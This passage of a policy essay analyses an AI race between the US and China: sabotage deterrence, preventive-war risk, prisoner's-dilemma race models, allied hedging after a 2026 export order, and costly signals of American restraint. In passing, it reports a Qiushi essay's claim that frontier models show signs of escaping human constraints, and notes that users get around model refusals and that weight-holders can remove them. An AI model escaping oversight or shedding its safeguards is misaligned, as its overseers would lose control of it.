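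Experts disagree about whether a faster race would raise or lower the risk of sabotage and preventive war. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous because governments will misjudge each other. She argues that a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself causes accidents and panic. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but racing gives both sides a reason to hide what they are doing.

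### Delay may be enough for a close rival

Abecassis also argues that sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the AI war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other and both keep going.

Delaying the leading American project would help a close rival much more than a distant one. If capability were doubling every month, China's seven-month lag would make the leading American system 128 times as capable as the Chinese one, and a five-month delay would reduce that to four times. A country ten years behind would gain almost nothing from the same delay. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly holds that the size of the gap would disempower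 China, not the date on which America crosses some threshold. But if the United States responded by delaying China's projects equally, the gap would return to its original size.

A threat of retaliation in kind might not prevent sabotage. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares the situation to chess, where a losing player will give up a rook to take a queen. A state behind in AI would accept damage to its own projects if the leader lost more. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe that the leader would risk a larger war over a damaged data centre.

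### Attacking a nuclear power

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq or Syria when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007, whereas the United States and China could each answer an attack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

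Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in a 2025 RAND commentary. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. The three warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other for signs that the critical moment had come. Mazarr adds that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on striking first.

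Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their proposal, which would at least give states agreed warnings and smaller steps before open conflict. That is a fair point, but a public doctrine of sabotage also gives every developer a reason to hide and protect its projects. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent, even though a company would install much the same protection against ordinary thieves.

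Some of the critics would prefer to make sabotage ineffective. Mazarr proposes that both countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects and then spend heavily on defences and spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. These measures would make a leader harder to sabotage, which would take away the one form of balancing available to a much weaker state.

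### Belief in a coming lead

Mueller argues that the actual pace of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. Even if Fearon is right that AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise could still attack.

Mueller's example of such desperation is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japanese leaders then expected to run out within about two years, and in December they attacked the United States, whose economy was several times the size of Japan's. They could choose war without expecting to win, as long as they thought waiting was worse.

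Rivals who doubt that a lead would be decisive might leave it unopposed, even if it is real. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Mazarr reports that neither government now seems to expect a sudden moment of decisive defeat. He thinks they are right, because superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and in some fields long before others. In the model above, the rival's chances would then fall only slightly each year, and it would never attack. This is a good reason to expect peace while progress stays gradual. But AI's measured progress in programming and mathematics has recently sped up, and a government could come to fear a sudden change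 long before it knew whether one was possible.

Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its power. He admits that Washington has little influence over such claims, since companies attract investment by making them.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same logic to argue against a US race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might risk a limited attack on it, betting that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

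Katzke and Futerman allow three reasons why rivals might not resort to sabotage or preventive war. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the argument for racing. The project might stay secret, though they think this is probably impossible at the scale it would need. Or the rivals might believe they could still win the race.

The last of these fits late 2026 best, because a country seven months behind can reasonably hope to catch up. By the same reasoning, a longer lead could make interference more likely. If chip controls and the crackdown on distillation pushed China far enough behind, its leaders might give up on catching up and have less to lose by interfering.

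The trap applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through economies and armies has little reason to fear an attack or to race regardless of the risks.

### Whether restraint can hold

If rivals would attack a state racing to build advanced AI, both sides might do better by agreeing not to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a game for RAND that can produce either dilemma.

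Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The first gets A and the second gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. Racing against a careful rival pays when

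(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 16. The table gives one country's expected result.

| Shared cost | Its own choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Careful | 60 | 34 |
| c = 10 | Race | 66 | 50 |
| c = 30 | Careful | 60 | 14 |
| c = 30 | Race | 46 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With a cost of 30, a country does best by copying its rival, so both can keep holding back if each trusts the other. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that ignoring the danger is rational because everyone shares the catastrophe but only the winner gets the prize. In this game, that holds unless the cost is large and the rival is holding back.

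The game has no move for sabotage, but if each country expected sabotage to halve the advantage of being first, the left side would fall from 16 to 8. Racing would no longer be worthwhile at a cost of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a matter of trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for this effect, and a credible threat of sabotage would be enough to produce it.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. At a cost of 10, racing is worth 6 more than restraint if AGI arrives in the current round. If the chance of that is 10 percent, both sides hold back only if careful development earns at least about 0.7 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to agree on while AGI looks distant. But careful development must earn more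 than racing in the meantime, which seems unlikely when companies compete to release the best model, unless accidents or regulation make racing expensive.

They acknowledge that their game treats both countries as identical, with the same beliefs. In practice, one government might fear an accident far more than the other. Following might also be better than leading, in which case neither has much reason to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

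### An attack by the leader

The leading state can also start a preventive war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways AGI might lead to such a war and judged the probability low. They thought a state would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The commitment problem helps to explain why. A state that had AGI before its enemy would know what the AI could do, and would expect good odds and smaller losses in a war. It would also know that its odds would worsen and its losses would grow once the enemy caught up. A state attacking to prevent a monopoly would have to guess what the AI could do, and would face a stronger opponent. The United States had a monopolist's advantages from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because it had so few bombs.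 An AI leader might not face that shortage, but China and Russia already have the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union was then trying to build.

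## Allies, middle powers and the leader's own restraint

Unlike China, most governments lack the chips, money and companies to oppose an American lead on their own, and few would risk sabotaging a project in the United States. They can help China, side with the United States, or hedge by staying on good terms with the leader while paying for an alternative in case it turns on them. Their choice depends on what they gain from the leader's models and chips, how much they fear losing them, and what a national alternative would cost. If Walt is right that states balance against threats and not just power, it also depends on how the leader behaves.

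### The cost of being cut off

In June 2026 America's allies learned how quickly they could lose access to its best AI models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

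SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) describes the reaction abroad. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Two French politicians, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, urged Europeans to back their own companies, such as Mistral AI in Paris.

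Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Washington had been worried that users could bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks, and had no dispute with Britain or France. But a hospital manager would lose access to the model whatever the reason for the restrictions.

A government can value an alternative to American AI as insurance. Suppose a year without American models would cost its economy $50 billion, the chance of losing them in any year is 10 percent, and a substitute would prevent 60 percent of the damage. The substitute is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $50 billion, or $3 billion a year. That would pay for data centres that run open-weight models, but not for a frontier laboratory. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the leading American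 ones, so a leader that frightens its allies may push some of them towards its main rival's AI.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They compare it to air power, where a state that buys its fighter jets abroad still depends on the seller. Independence in AI requires chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and a shortage of any one holds back the rest, so a country that buys chips faster than it builds power stations will have idle chips.

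### What governments had done by late 2026

| Action | Kind of response | Would it have happened without an American lead? |
|---|---|---|
| China's third national chip fund, May 2024 | Internal balancing | Probably, but on a smaller scale |
| China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 | Diplomatic opposition, short of an alliance | Perhaps |
| Japanese and Dutch limits on selling chip-making equipment to China, 2023 | Bandwagoning with the United States, or balancing against China | No |
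| The United Arab Emirates' data centre campus with American companies, announced May 2025 | Bandwagoning | The data centres perhaps, the partnership no |
| European Union plan for AI "gigafactories", February 2025 | Hedging | In part |
| India's national AI mission, March 2024 | Hedging | Mostly |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cooperation on safety | Yes |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Cooperation on safety | Yes |

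The answers in the last column are judgements, and China's is the easiest to check against dates. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2017 it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both came years before the American chip controls of 2022. China was also spending more on imported chips than on imported oil, which alone gave it a reason to make its own. But the third fund, set up after the controls, was as large as the first two together, at 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). The controls probably explain part of that increase, and that part counts as balancing against the United States.

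China's statements in November 2026 focused on AI safety. On 3 November its planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning may be sincere, but it also suits a country that is behind, because a worldwide slowdown would give it time to catch up.

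Europe and India are hedging, but with sums that are tiny beside private investment in American AI. The European plan set aside €20 billion for very large data centres, and India's mission has about $1.25 billion over five years. Neither programme could match the United States, but either could keep public services running through a cut-off like the one in June. India also wants models that work well in its own languages, and would want them whichever country led. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, so it is hedging against the United States while moving closer to it.

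Segal doubts that middle powers can achieve AI sovereignty if frontier models keep needing colossal amounts of energy and capital. Their governments hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, and that they can gain an advantage in one part of the supply chain. The Netherlands already has such an advantage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the Dutch bargaining power, but so far they have mostly used it to support Washington.

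The Gulf states have gone furthest in joining the leader. In 2024 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Emirates then won American support for an AI campus planned to use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Unlike the Manhattan Project, American AI companies take foreign investment, and an Emirati fund has bought a stake in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund one in Anthropic.

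No group of states had formed an alliance to build frontier AI against the United States. The Paris Call seems unlikely to be the start of one, because its signatories include companies behind the American lead. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November with the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

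The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of AI alone. The AI companies that signed Macron's Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the Call is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants to take international rules on AI to the G20, which it chairs in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the goal a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human control of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. If such rules ever bound American companies, they would restrain the leader, and Washington might see them as soft balancing. For now, the governments backing the rules seem more afraid of the technology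 than of the United States.

### American restraint after 1945

*After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, is the best-known account of how a leader can weaken other states' motive to oppose it. Ikenberry says a state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or tie itself to institutions that give weaker states a say. He calls the last choice strategic restraint and argues that the United States made it after 1945, through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and NATO. Its allies worried less about being bullied or abandoned, and in return they accepted its leadership. American politics was also open enough for foreign officials to see decisions coming and lobby against them.

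It is hard to tell how much of the allies' loyalty came from this restraint, because the Soviet army nearby also gave them a reason to stay loyal. Restraint did not remove the wish for independence. France tested its own atomic bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. But it stayed in the alliance, and neither France nor Britain ever joined a coalition against the United States. Restraint seems to have led possible opponents to hedge against American power instead of opposing it.

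The order of June 2026 was close to the opposite of what Ikenberry describes. Allied governments had no say in it and no warning.

His argument also assumes that the leader expects its advantage to fade. Such a state gains by giving up some freedom now in exchange for rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. A state entering an intelligence explosion would expect its advantage to grow, so it would have little reason to make that bargain at the time when other states feared it most.

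### Signals that a leader will not use its power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"), even if it easily could. This reassurance would be meant to protect the United States, because a frightened rival might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest claim only that the policy deserves to be weighed against the alternatives, not that it is the best one.

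They see two main difficulties. A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. And intentions can change even without a change of government, because the same people may want more once dominance is within reach.

They then compare four kinds of costly signal. In a made-up example, suppose dominating its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive government, and it first gives up 20 to signal restraint.

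| Signal | Example | Result if it tramples | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 0 |
| Sunk cost, paid now | Research on keeping models within limits | 80 | −20 |
| Instalment cost, paid later whatever happens | Continuing that research every year | 80 | −20 |
| Tied hands, paid only for breaking the promise | A public pledge | 80 | 0 |
| Reducible cost, paid now and returned for keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | 80 | 0 |

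If a leader gains 100 more from trampling other states than from holding back, sunk and instalment costs don't change that difference, however large they are. An aggressive government would gladly bear them to avoid an early attack. Tied hands and reducible costs change the choice only if they reach 100, and lasting dominance could be worth more than any penalty a democracy would accept.

Patell and Guest find a weakness in each practical measure for reassuring other states. Diplomatic assurances are easy to give. Washington could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but foreigners may not know that record, and power may change the officials. It could allow Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, though announcing this might suggest that a new weapon was coming. Congress could also demand a vote before any first strike. A 2014 bill, however,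 covered only fighting expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might take hours and involve no soldiers.

Developers could write a rule to respect sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But users regularly get models to do what developers forbid, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals cheaply. To trust this rule, rivals would also have to be sure that no secret model existed and that the current model would not help build a successor without the rule.

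Patell and Guest's most ambitious proposals use hardware to hold the United States to its promises. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons able to fire only after an enemy attack, or a device that cuts power to its own military data centres if it strikes first. The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement is a loose precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a state able to overpower its rivals might seize the chips back, and an enemy could fake the evidence that triggers the device. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything of this kind today.

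They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, and their model shows why. A rival should attack only if the expected harm of waiting exceeds the harm of war. Suppose American abuse of a decisive advantage would do the rival 100 units of harm, and a war would do it 60. If the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that America would get it, and a 70 percent chance that America would abuse it, the expected harm of waiting is 28, so it waits. If it becomes certain of the first two, the expected harm rises to 70, and it attacks. Signals that lowered the chance of abuse to 50 percent would then reduce the expected harm to 50 and prevent the war. So weak signals can still matter, provided the leader has sent them before its rivals reach that certainty.

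### What a company's pause tells rivals

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones.

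The delay puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure the project thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continues during the six-week delay with the same chips and the existing models.

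The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout an intelligence explosion, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) reports a separate run of the same forecasting model, in which a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use up little more than half of China's average lag.

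A Chinese official would learn little about American intentions from any of this. Both a restrained company and an aggressive one would want a safer model, so the delay is a sunk cost in Patell and Guest's sense. Better security also protects the lead by making the weights harder to steal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and wants to keep the export controls. But he also favours coordination with China on safety and praises the White House for its steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing.

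Lifland wants a much stronger signal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume slowly only if China insisted on racing. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. A pause across the whole industry would be harder to dismiss than six weeks at one company, but it would give China time, and no company can impose it on its competitors. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies made this last point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

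### A lead that belongs to companies

The American government cannot freely use this lead or give it away. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, the Pentagon could blacklist the company but not force it to agree, and Anthropic sued.

Washington is better at denying access to others. Just Security called the breadth of the June order unprecedented, and one letter was enough to withdraw two models worldwide. Americans lost access too, because the government could not operate the service itself and so could not block only the people it was targeting.

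Washington is a poor partner for a state that wants lasting access to AI models, because it can withdraw a model overnight but cannot promise that a company won't retire or reprice one. Segal notes that the companies could also cut off weaker states on their own in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, so a small country has to keep both Washington and the companies happy.

Private ownership also makes the lead less threatening to other states. Companies want foreign customers, so they spread technology that a government might hoard. This makes the lead look more like sea power than like an army. If Washington took over the leading laboratories, it could use the lead more easily, but other states would have more reason to fear it.

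Rivals may not distinguish between the US government and American companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, by treating the company's ability as an extension of American state power. To reassure such rivals, the United States would have to bind both its government and its companies, and it has trouble binding either.

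Segal describes the Communist Party as firmly in command of China's technology firms, so if China took the lead in AI, a promise of restraint from Beijing would cover the companies as well. But no independent court or legislature could hold the party to it.
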